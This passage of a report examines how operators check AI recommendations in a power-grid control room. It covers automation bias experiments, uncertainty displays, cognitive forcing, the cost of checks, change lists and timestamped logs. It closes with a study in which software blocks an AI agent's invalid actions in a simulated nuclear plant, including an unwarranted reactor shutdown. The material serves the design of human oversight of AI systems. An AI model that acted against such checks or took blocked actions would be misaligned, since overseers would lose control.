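If a second simulator from another supplier draws on the same database as the first, it addresses only the last row. The neural network in AINETUS has the same limitation, because it needs the same figures for generation and demand. Comparing calculated with measured flows can reveal a switch in the wrong position but not the outdated Denholm limit, because the limit does not affect how power flows. A timestamp beside the limit might show the operator that the figure was old.

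Data that appear independent can also share a source. Two wind forecasts from different companies may start from the same weather model, and two databases may both rely on one engineer to enter a new limit.

The main drawback is probably maintenance. Engineers would have to update a second model every time someone built a line or replaced a transformer, and if they neglected it, it would soon cause false alarms. Operators would also have to investigate disagreements. If an independent check caught 30 of the 40 data errors but wrongly disputed 2% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, it would produce 198 false disagreements, nearly seven for each error it caught. At ten recommendations a shift, an operator would face a false disagreement about once every five shifts, which seems tolerable. If the check wrongly disputed 20%, the operator would face about two every shift and might soon learn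 to dismiss them.

A control room that could not afford a complete second system might check only the figures that an action depends on most. For the split at Ashby, these would be the Denholm limit, the position of the busbar switch and the northern wind output.

### When uncertainty helped people reject wrong advice

There is some experimental evidence that showing uncertainty can help people catch errors. In an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed uncrewed vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an AI recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight, the AI's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

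The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the AI's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The fullest also showed uncertainty, through statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and by making the affected symbols partly transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the results for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the basic one. These averages can be used to estimate the basic display's results, along with sensitivity and response bias for all three.

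| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| d′ (estimated) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| c (estimated) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

When the display also showed uncertainty, people accepted right advice about as often but rejected considerably more wrong advice. Their sensitivity rose and their response bias moved towards rejection, as expected if the display exposed faults. In the later vehicle-selection experiments, by contrast, showing the calculation led people to accept more right advice but not to catch more errors.

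The wording may explain why this worked when the labels "somewhat confident" and "highly confident" did not. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the conditions that go into a recommendation from the AI's confidence in the recommendation as a whole. Participants who read that the effect of fog is uncertain know what to think about, while those who read "somewhat confident" know only that something might be wrong. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment described here compared the two kinds of wording directly.

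Participants also trusted the AI's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but adding reasons alone made no reliable difference. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants neither took longer to decide nor reported a higher workload.

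That accuracy limits how far the results apply to a control room. Participants never saw a convincing projection based on false data, so the experiment did not test whether they would believe one. The AI was also wrong on 37.5% of missions, which gave people good reason to look for errors. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so the increase from 67% to 81% amounts to less than half an extra error caught per person.

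*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) found similar benefits in a later experiment, in which people defended a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles. One display showed the vehicles and proposed routes, a second added the AI's reasons, and a third also added uncertainties. With the fuller displays, people performed better and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely. They reported no significant increase in workload but took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

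### Projected outcomes and uncertainty are different additions

SAT level 3 includes both projected outcomes and their uncertainty, and experiments that add them separately suggest that they have different effects. Selkowitz and colleagues added them separately in a 2016 study that Bhaskara reviews. Participants watched a simulated robot accompany a squad of soldiers along a route with obstacles. The fuller displays used red blocks to show the robot's projected resource use, and the fullest added half-transparent blocks for resources it might use.

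The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants what was happening and what would happen next. People who saw projected outcomes understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted the results better and trusted the robot more than people who saw only its status and reasons. The group that also saw uncertainty did not differ reliably from any other group in understanding or trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Selkowitz was one of Chen's co-authors, so the two findings are not fully independent.

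These participants monitored the robot and did not have to accept or reject its advice. Better situation awareness might help an operator catch a wrong recommendation, but the experiment did not test that.

Showing projected outcomes can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people chose routes for a team of soldiers. A bar graph showed how each choice would affect the resources needed for the whole mission. In the first experiment, the graph did not affect the resources people used. In the second, people with the graph used more fuel than those who had only the reasons, but less than those with the most basic display. Perhaps the graph drew attention away from more important information, but the results do not establish this.

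Users may also dislike information that helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, while performance improved. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two experiments, also warns that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. Lower trust can be appropriate. An operator at Ashby who learns that the load on the Denholm line could be from 87% to 105% should trust the 96% figure a little less. A control room that chose its display by satisfaction ratings might remove the range because it lowered trust.

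### What recent experiments combine

More recent experiments at the University of Western Australia are larger, but they do not test projections on their own. In their 2023 vehicle-selection experiment, Gegoff and colleagues always showed the projected impact of route conditions together with the calculation behind each score. That display did not reliably improve correct rejections, but the experiment did not test whether projections alone would.

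This experiment included faulty projections. For instance, the system might add 10 minutes to a vehicle's travel time when a storm would add 14. The map beside the projection always showed the correct figure, yet participants still missed about a third of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable system. An operator at Ashby with the outdated limit would have a harder task, because the correct figure was not on the screen.

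Two sets of experiments from 2025 also combined projections with other details, so neither can show what the projections contributed. Gegoff and colleagues separated the effects of additional information from those of recommendations, but did not test projections on their own. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose between a less detailed display and one that showed the calculation and projected impact together.

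Older experiments have a related limitation. All 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added information cumulatively, so people who saw projections generally saw reasons as well. The results for situation awareness still varied. Operators had better situation awareness when an uncrewed aircraft's display showed its past, present and projected flight path, but not when a robot announced that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" instead of just announcing the turn.

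The creators of the SAT model have suggested that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Such a display would suit an operator with half an hour to relieve the Corley line, but it would omit the sentence "The Denholm line has room to spare", which could have helped the operator notice the outdated limit.

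## Getting operators to check the advice

Reasons, projections and independent data can expose a wrong recommendation only if the operator looks at them. A competent operator may decide not to, because most checks confirm that the advice was right and every check takes time from other work.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

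chance that the advice is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that 2% of the AI's recommendations at Ashby are wrong, that a check reveals 80% of those errors, and that catching one avoids 100 minutes of outage. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes of outage. If a minute of the operator's time counts the same as a minute of outage, a one-minute check is worthwhile, but a two-minute check takes more time than it saves. On these figures, it is reasonable for an operator to skip the two-minute check, even though this will sometimes let an error through.

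The two-minute check would save time overall if more than 2.5% of recommendations were wrong, and the one-minute check if more than 1.25% were. Improving the AI therefore makes checking harder to justify. If only 0.5% of recommendations were wrong, catching the errors would save an average of 24 seconds per recommendation, so a check would have to take less than that. A check that cannot reveal the error, such as rerunning the split with the outdated Denholm limit, never saves time, however quick it is.

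The error rate may also differ from one afternoon to the next. Suppose that temporary line limits are in force on a tenth of afternoons, and that most errors occur then:

| | Share of afternoons | Advice that is wrong | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No temporary limits | 90% | 1% | 0.8 minutes |
| Temporary limits in force | 10% | 11% | 8.8 minutes |
| All afternoons | 100% | 2% | 1.6 minutes |

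Operators who know whether temporary limits are in force that afternoon should check the advice if they are, even if the check takes two minutes, and skip it if they are not, even if it takes only one.

### What the formula leaves out

A minute without power for a whole town matters far more than a minute of one operator's time. But the operator spends time checking the advice on every shift, while the customers suffer the outage.

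Rare catastrophes also make checking more valuable. Suppose that one in 50 of the AI's wrong recommendations would cause a blackout as bad as 10,000 minutes of ordinary outage, and that the others would still cause 100 minutes each. The average loss per error rises to 298 minutes, and a two-minute check saves 4.8 minutes instead of 1.6. But at ten recommendations a shift, the AI would make an error this serious only about once in 250 shifts. An operator could work for a year without seeing one and conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

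Operators rarely know the error rate. After 100 right recommendations in a row, an operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. The true rate could still be above or below 2.5%, the level above which the two-minute check is worth doing.

People can also choose badly with the information they have. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), they may not recognise that they have an alternative to the automation, may misjudge how good each option is, or may knowingly pick the worse one. For example, an operator who has forgotten that the maintenance desk can confirm a line's limit won't consider whether to call.

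In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a loop that leads operators to check advice less over time. Each correct piece of advice raises an operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less. Usually nothing bad happens, which reinforces the habit. In their account, an automation failure has the opposite effect, so they and their colleagues in Berlin tested whether people who had experienced one would check more.

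### Letting operators experience a failure

In the Berlin experiments, engineering students monitored a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. This let the software record which readings each student had looked at.

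Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used these records in 2008 to measure how thoroughly people check. For each diagnosis, they calculated the share of the readings needed to verify it that the participant had opened before acting. Some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of the aid during training, which made their checking significantly more thorough, though still incomplete. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it, most of them without having checked it properly.

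Reichenbach and colleagues then tested 88 students with an aid that failed during the work itself. All the students had practised for about four hours, passed a test and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| | No earlier failure | One failure at the start |
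|---|---|---|
| Needed readings opened (longer sessions only) | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference in accepted errors was statistically significant, although only 11 students made the error. Checking more thoroughly took no measurable extra time. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned, so a trust questionnaire at the end of the session would not have shown most of the benefit.

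Training with an aid that misses faults can help people catch later misses, but not wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained one group of students with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. They only warned a second group that the aid might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the warned group overlooked it too, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced misses in training. By the second miss, the groups performed almost equally well, because the first miss had taught the warned group the same lesson. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students accepted it, in almost equal numbers from each group.

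The students seem to have learned to distrust the alarm but kept trusting the diagnosis. To get operators to question recommendations, a control room would therefore need to train them with plausible wrong recommendations, including some caused by outdated limits, and not just with failed alarms. Such training requires simulator time and someone to invent convincing errors. It might also lead operators to reject more good advice, which the counts of accepted errors do not measure.

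All these participants were students, and the final error came within about two hours of work. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The student results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the 44 students who experienced an early failure still accepted the last wrong diagnosis.

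### Making operators think before they accept

The effects of training have to last until the next error, but a display can prompt operators to check the advice at every decision. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt a quick, intuitive judgement and make a person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI writing tools, traces these steps to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

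A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, the usual reference for cognitive forcing with AI advice, tested interventions that withheld information or made people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, these interventions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. The tasks were separate decisions, unlike those in a control-room shift, where one switching action affects the next. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people tended to find the most effective interventions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

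The benefit did not appear in another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

If operators are asked to decide before they see the AI's advice, they have their own judgement to compare it with. If the operator at Ashby had planned to shift generation and the AI proposed a split, the difference would be a reason to look closer. But people can commit to a correct judgement and still abandon it when the AI disagrees, as users of the chat assistant usually did in Nguyen and colleagues' drone experiment.

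This measure is also slow, because operators have to find a remedy by hand, which is the work the AI is meant to save them. It might be enough for operators to name the lines with the least spare capacity before the proposal appears, which might remind them of the Denholm phone call. The control room could also ask them to work out a full solution by hand for a few of the problems the AI advises on each week. That would protect only those few cases, but it would keep manual skills in use and help estimate how often the AI is wrong.

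Delaying the advice gives operators time to form a view but doesn't require them to form one. An operator with other work may do that work until the recommendation appears. At Ashby, a two-minute delay would use up a twelfth of the 24 minutes between the AI's proposal and the deadline, and during a faster emergency it could do real harm.

Some indirect evidence supports setting aside time for operators to check advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others with two versions of a diagnostic aid. One recommended actions, and the other carried them out unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. People using the veto version spent more time cross-checking. However, time pressure differed between the groups and practice had strong effects, so the reserved interval may not explain the difference.

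Showing all of an answer can work better than holding part of it back. In research cited by *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. A person can check a complete solution for the faulty step.

Requiring operators to give a reason for accepting advice is meant to make them look for one, but they could copy "The Denholm line has room to spare" from the AI's own explanation and learn nothing. It is better to ask them why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites earlier research which found that this question significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But it still takes time to answer, and after many sound recommendations an operator may type "nothing obvious" without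 thinking.

### Making the check cheaper

The alternative to forcing, which makes accepting advice take more effort, is to make the advice easier to check. Across five studies with 731 participants cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it.

Manzey and colleagues found a similar effect of effort in an experiment in which 42 students had an automated aid and 14 worked without one. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. For the hardest faults, they also had to intervene in the system to distinguish between two possible causes, and completion fell to 91.1%. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair after one confirmation were the most likely to skip these interventions. At Ashby, the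 equivalent step would be phoning the maintenance desk, which takes more effort than reading another number on the screen.

A display can shorten the check by identifying the one reading that would disprove the recommendation, which a confidence label does not do. For the split, it might show "Safe only if the Denholm limit is still 1,000 megawatts", with the date of the last update and the maintenance desk's number.

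Suppose that this pointer takes 20 seconds to follow and reveals half of all errors. With the original figures, it saves an average of one minute per recommendation, for a net gain of 40 seconds. The full one-minute check saves 1.6 minutes, for a net gain of 36 seconds. But an operator who has followed the pointer has less reason to continue, because the remaining 40 seconds of the full check would reveal another 30% of the errors and save only 36 seconds on average. A pointer to the wrong reading could therefore be worse than none, since it would direct attention away from the real fault. To avoid this, the designers have to anticipate which assumption is likely to fail.

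Letting operators reach the raw data in one step also helps with errors that the designers did not foresee, because it does not depend on the software choosing the right reading. An operator who clicks on "Denholm 83%" could see the predicted flow, the limit, and the source and age of each figure. If the assumptions were editable too, the operator could replace 1,000 with 800 and see the overload. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which users were better able to verify and correct an AI's work when they could see and change its subgoals and assumptions.

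When students in the vehicle-selection experiments had to click once to see the system's calculation, they usually did not open it. Displays may therefore need to always show the figure most likely to be wrong beside the recommendation, although this makes the screen more crowded.

### Checking on a busy shift

Checking a recommendation is harder to justify when other work is waiting. If two alarms need attention and each minute of delay does three times the usual harm, a one-minute check does as much harm as three minutes of delay normally would, and it is no longer worthwhile in the original example. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency, or insufficient checking of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

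Professional experience does not fully protect operators from following bad advice either. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who had to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots made better decisions with accurate information from an automated aid than with no aid, but worse decisions when the information was inaccurate, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Inaccurate information did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing.

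A compulsory check during a busy period may only shift the risk, because alarms have to wait while the operator does it. Operators can do some of the checking earlier. If confirming every temporary limit at the start of a shift took ten minutes, that would average one minute for each of the shift's ten recommendations, spent when nothing was urgent. That check would miss a limit that changed later, as the Denholm limit may have done at 13:50. The crew would still need to confirm new changes as they arrived, perhaps by assigning a colleague to do it.

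Managers also influence whether operators have time to check the advice. Gaube and colleagues count available time among the organisational conditions for oversight. An employer that expects operators to verify every recommendation, but staffs the room as though they accept them all, leaves no time for the checks.

### When a check becomes a routine click

Operators may learn to complete a forced check without thinking. Manzey and colleagues found similar behaviour among students whose checks were voluntary. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the diagnostic aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Yet 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who accepted it had spent no longer on each reading than usual,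 while those who caught the error had slowed down.

Reichenbach and colleagues questioned students immediately after the final diagnosis. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. A display that counted clicks would have recorded all four students' checks as complete. Only one student had noticed all the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

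The same experiments also provide evidence that people can keep checking advice properly. Of the 77 students who rejected the final wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Students who had seen 20 right diagnoses in a row were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped only those they did not need. They still completed about 93% of the necessary steps, so they seem to have become more efficient rather than more careless.

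These results come from hours of voluntary checking, so they cannot show what happens after months of compulsory prompts. The reminder on every mission in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment was more like a compulsory prompt, and it did not guarantee a good check.

Operators might take prompts seriously for longer if they saw fewer of them. With the invented figures for temporary limits, a prompt on every recommendation would precede sound advice 49 times out of 50. Prompting only on afternoons with temporary limits would take a tenth as many prompts, and about one in nine would precede wrong advice. Those prompts would cover 55% of all errors, but the other 45% would come without a prompt.

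The prompt could also make it harder to confirm a limit without checking it. The operator could type in the Denholm limit from the maintenance record instead of ticking a box marked "limits verified". Someone who has to enter 800 next to a displayed 1,000 is less likely to overlook the difference, although an operator in a hurry could still copy the 1,000 from the screen.

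## Timestamped logs of actions and changes

A log gives operators another quick way to check advice. Its timestamps can show whether the AI calculated a recommendation before or after something changed on the grid. But reading a log takes time and attention, and experiments have had mixed results on whether a list of changes helps people who are already busy.

### Records for operators and records for investigators

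People use the word "log" for three records that have different readers and need different contents.

| Record | Who reads it, and when | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Operators, before acting on advice and throughout the shift | Who or what proposed, decided or did something, and when |
| Change list | Operators, after their attention has been elsewhere | What changed, where and when, whatever the cause |
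| Audit record | Investigators, engineers and regulators, days or years later | Everything needed to reconstruct an event, including the AI's full input data, its software version and what the screen showed |

If a colleague opens a breaker (a switch that can cut the current on a line), the event belongs in all three. The phone call about the damaged joint on the Denholm line belongs in the action log, but software cannot add the lower limit to a change list until somebody enters that limit.

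The three records can draw on the same stored data if each reader gets a suitable view of it. An investigator may want thousands of measurements and have weeks to study them, while an operator with half an hour needs a few relevant entries. A company that kept only the operators' short log might be unable to find out later what the AI had calculated. The audit record also needs to be protected from editing, since people involved in an accident may have reasons to change it.

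### What the entries should record

To let operators check AI advice, an action log needs eight kinds of information, though not every entry needs all of them.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Event time | When something happened |
| Entry time | When a person or device recorded it |
| Actor | The person, AI or automatic equipment responsible |
| Data version | The time of the measurements and forecasts that the AI used |
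| Proposal | The recommended action and its projected effects |
| Decision | Whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected it, and why |
| Execution | What people or equipment then did |
| Observed result | What the measurements showed afterwards |

The data version is the easiest field to leave out, because a display can work without it. But in the following example, the data version reveals the error.

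### An invented log with old data

On another afternoon at Ashby, all the limits in the database are correct. A third line, from Ashby to Easton, carries 220 megawatts. At 13:51, a colleague sees that equipment on this line is overheating and opens a breaker to take the line out of service. But the data feed to the AI stalled at 13:40, so the recommendation that appears at 14:02 is still based on data that show the line in service.

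| Event time | Entry time | Actor | Data version | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:51 | 13:53 | Colleague | – | Execution: opened breaker, Easton line out of service |
| 14:02 | 14:02 | AI | 13:40 | Proposal: split the busbar at Ashby. Projected: Corley 94%, Denholm 83% |
| 14:05 | 14:05 | Operator | – | Decision: rejected, data older than the Easton outage. Restarted data feed |
| 14:08 | 14:08 | AI | 14:07 | Proposal: shift 350 megawatts of generation from north to south. Projected: Corley 98%, Denholm 66% |
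| 14:11 | 14:11 | Operator | – | Decision: accepted |
| 14:29 | 14:30 | Operator | – | Execution: shift of generation complete |
| 14:40 | 14:40 | Grid software | – | Observed result: Corley 97%, Denholm 66% |

After the split, the Denholm and Easton lines would have shared a section of busbar. With the Easton line out of service, its 220 megawatts would have moved to the Denholm line, raising the load there from 830 to 1,050 megawatts, or 105% of the limit.

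The first recommendation looks right, and the projection looks safe because it uses the same old data. The recommendation appeared 11 minutes after the breaker opened, so an operator could reasonably but wrongly assume that the AI had taken the outage into account. The operator discovers the error by comparing 13:40 with 13:51.

Software could make this comparison by listing every logged action with an event time later than the recommendation's data version. A match would mean that someone should recalculate, though the advice might still be right, since most switching elsewhere on the grid would make no difference to Ashby. If recalculating took only seconds and newer data were available, the software could do it automatically and withdraw the old advice before anyone saw it. If the software can't do this, as happened here because the feed had stalled, the operator needs to see the timestamps.

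The comparison works only if people record events promptly. If the colleague had entered the outage at 14:20, an operator reading the log at 14:05 would not have found it. If the log kept only entry times, an investigator might conclude that the breaker had opened after the AI gave its advice. The clocks also have to agree. If the AI's clock ran 15 minutes fast, it would label the 13:40 data as 13:55, and the recommendation would seem to account for the outage.

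Recent data can be wrong too. On the afternoon of the Denholm phone call, data saved at 14:01 would pass the test but still contain the old limit of 1,000 megawatts. The log would help only if the colleague had written something like "13:50 Denholm limit reduced to 800" and the operator compared that entry with the limit in the AI's calculation.

A busy grid makes the relevant change harder to find. If the control room recorded one change a minute, the log would contain about 22 changes between 13:40 and 14:02, and only one of them would matter for the split.

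### Finding changes with a list

Much of the experimental evidence on change lists comes from simulated naval air defence, in which people watch aircraft on a map and must notice when one does something threatening. Harvey Smallman developed a tool for this task called Change History EXplicit (CHEX). It detects changes automatically and lists the time, the aircraft and what changed. Clicking on a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and clicking on an aircraft highlights its rows in the list.

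People are poor at finding such changes without help, and they tend not to know it. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* summarises a 2003 experiment by Smallman and St. John with undergraduates. Those who had only the map correctly identified 34% of critical changes, and their confidence in their ability dropped by 26% after they tried the task. When the map showed 40 aircraft, CHEX improved the speed of identification by 80% compared with the map alone and by 40% compared with a display that circled each changed aircraft in red. A list without links to the map helped somewhat, but people had to work out which symbol each row referred to.

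In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared replays with lists as ways to catch up after an interruption. They divided 35 people among five displays. Each person monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute sessions and reported significant changes, which averaged 36 per session. The screen went blank five times in each session, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. People with the basic replay could press a button to watch the missed period at 20 times normal speed.

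| | Map only | Basic replay | CHEX list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a change that happened on screen | 17 seconds | 22 seconds | 1 second |
| Time to report a change that happened during an interruption | 23 seconds | 32 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Changes detected | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The times exclude the interruptions. The replay took time to watch, and people could miss a change in it as easily as they could live. They still pressed the button more than 30 times a session, and as often in the last session as in the first. A control room that judged the tool by how often operators used it would have considered it a success.

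Results from the other two displays showed that people need to know what has changed as well as where. When red triangles marked the changed aircraft during the replay, people detected almost 80% of changes. When the triangles stayed on the live map until people reported the change, people missed few changes but often guessed what the change was, so they made more errors than with any other display.

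These results are impressive, but the CHEX list described every significant change, and the task was to report those same changes. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a change that the software had missed, such as a new limit agreed by phone. They might stop looking for changes outside the list. The experiment also had only seven people per display, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

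### What a history display can and cannot restore

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery from an interruption into four stages. People prepare for the interruption if they can, recall afterwards what they were doing, find out what has changed, and work out what the changes mean and how to respond. A change list mainly helps them find the changes. An operator returning from a phone call could read "Easton line out of service" and still not realise that this made the busbar split unsafe.

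*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) found hints of this limitation. Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes and left the room six times for about two minutes. Three had only the normal displays, which already included a message history. The other six also had a timeline with a symbol for each past event. Three of these six could click a symbol to see the map as it was at that moment, and the other three could also play an animation.

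Students with a timeline detected 90% of events, compared with 75% for those without one. When several responses were possible but one fitted the earlier events best, the timeline didn't reliably help students choose it. When only one response was suitable, the paper reports significantly better choices with a timeline, but the p-value was 0.102, just above the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. Recovery time did not differ reliably either. With three students per group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit or produced an apparent one by chance.

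Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied mostly on the symbols for targets and threats, and used the drone status symbols only when they had to report every event at the end of an interruption. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that matter for the operator's goals.

### When the list competes with other work

In the early CHEX experiments, people's main job was to find changes. The benefit disappeared when people had to do other tasks at the same time, as operators usually do. Vallières and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, had 51 students defend a simulated ship. The students classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fired missiles at them. Meanwhile, they had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed safe became hostile. About half the students had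 a CHEX list beside the radar screen.

The researchers then gave 39 other students a simpler version in which they only had to detect the changes.

| | Several tasks at once | Change detection only |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 14.9% with the list, 13.2% without (no reliable difference) | Significantly fewer with the list |
| Mental load (out of 10) | 7.2 with the list, 6.3 without | 6.0 with the list, 7.2 without |
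| Time spent looking at the list | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Aircraft selected through the list | 13% | 46% |

The list did not significantly increase the total number of missed changes in the busy version. But students with the list missed more of the changes they had looked at, according to eye-tracking data, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. Vallières and colleagues conclude that the extra information overloaded the students' attention, so they looked at changes without taking them in. Students in the Berlin experiments similarly opened the right readings but could not report what they had seen.

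Students may have noticed some of the changes they were recorded as missing. A change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds, and looking at the aircraft's row in the list also counted as looking at the change. A student who read and understood the row but was busy firing at something else would therefore be recorded as having looked at the change and missed it. In a control room, not noticing an outage and noticing it too late to act would need different remedies.

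Several things could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones:

- **Competing tasks.** Time spent reading the list was time away from the aircraft. When detecting changes was the only task, students used the list far more and found the work easier.
- **Irrelevant entries.** Of the 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, only eight were critical, but the list included them all. St. John and colleagues' list contained only significant changes.
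- **Less room for improvement.** Students without the list missed only 13% of critical changes, compared with 40% for people with only the map in the 2005 experiment. They had at most ten aircraft to watch, and no interruptions.
- **No alert.** A sound accompanied each new row in the 2005 experiment, but not in this one.

The number of competing tasks is the best-supported explanation, because the list helped in the simpler version even though it was just as full and silent. The evidence is not conclusive, because in the simpler version the software also worked out each aircraft's threat level for the students, and changes they had already reported turned grey in the list.

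A related experiment, reported in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), added interruptions to the busy version by replacing the screen with questions for 24 seconds in half of the scenarios. Students with a change list took 2.6 seconds to resume work, against 2.1 seconds for those with no aid, and reported more mental load and time pressure. They also seemed to defend the ship less well, but this difference was not statistically significant. Students with a timeline of approaching aircraft took longest to resume, at 3.0 seconds, and defended the ship significantly less well than those with no aid.

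Half a second hardly matters to a grid operator who has half an hour, though a higher workload might matter. The list also had little chance to help in this experiment, because the researchers ensured that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it. They did this to isolate the effect of losing concentration. A change list could help much more when an operator has missed something important, such as the Easton outage.

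### A shorter list beside the recommendation

Vallières and colleagues suggest putting the most important changes at the top of the list or showing them on the radar. A display of AI advice could use the data version to choose which changes to show, listing only those that happened after the AI's data were saved and that affect equipment in its calculation. At 14:02, the operator at Ashby would see one line beside the recommendation: "Since this was calculated: Easton line out of service, 13:51."

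One line should take much less attention than a separate table of 22 changes. But the filter would have to identify which equipment mattered, and if it wrongly left out the Easton line, the empty space might reassure the operator. A link to the full list would partly guard against this, though operators may rarely open it.

These experiments measured whether people noticed changes in a situation. None of them tested such a display or asked people to judge advice from an AI. An operator who notices a change still has to connect it with the recommendation, so better change detection would not necessarily raise the correct rejection rate.

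### Logs that include what the AI did

Newer designs record the AI's own proposals. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) built a log for an AI agent that operates a simulated nuclear plant by itself. They call it a decision-path log because it records the steps that led to each action as well as the final outcome.

The agent uses a language model and a written procedure that the researchers have converted into a graph, or network, of steps, conditions and equipment. It works in a loop:

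1. Software reads the state of the simulated plant and finds the current step in the procedure.
2. The language model chooses an action from a fixed set and gives a reason.
3. Other software checks whether the action has a valid form and whether the simulator can carry it out.
4. If the action passes, the simulator carries it out. If it fails, nothing happens to the plant.
5. The log records the time, procedure step, action, reason and result of the check, with the state of the plant before the action. For accepted actions, it also records the state afterwards.

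In a demonstration, the software accepted two attempted actions and blocked four that the researchers had deliberately made invalid. For example, it accepted a setting of 1 for a feedwater valve but blocked 1.5, because the maximum was 1. It also blocked an attempt to shut down the reactor at a procedure step that did not call for a shutdown.

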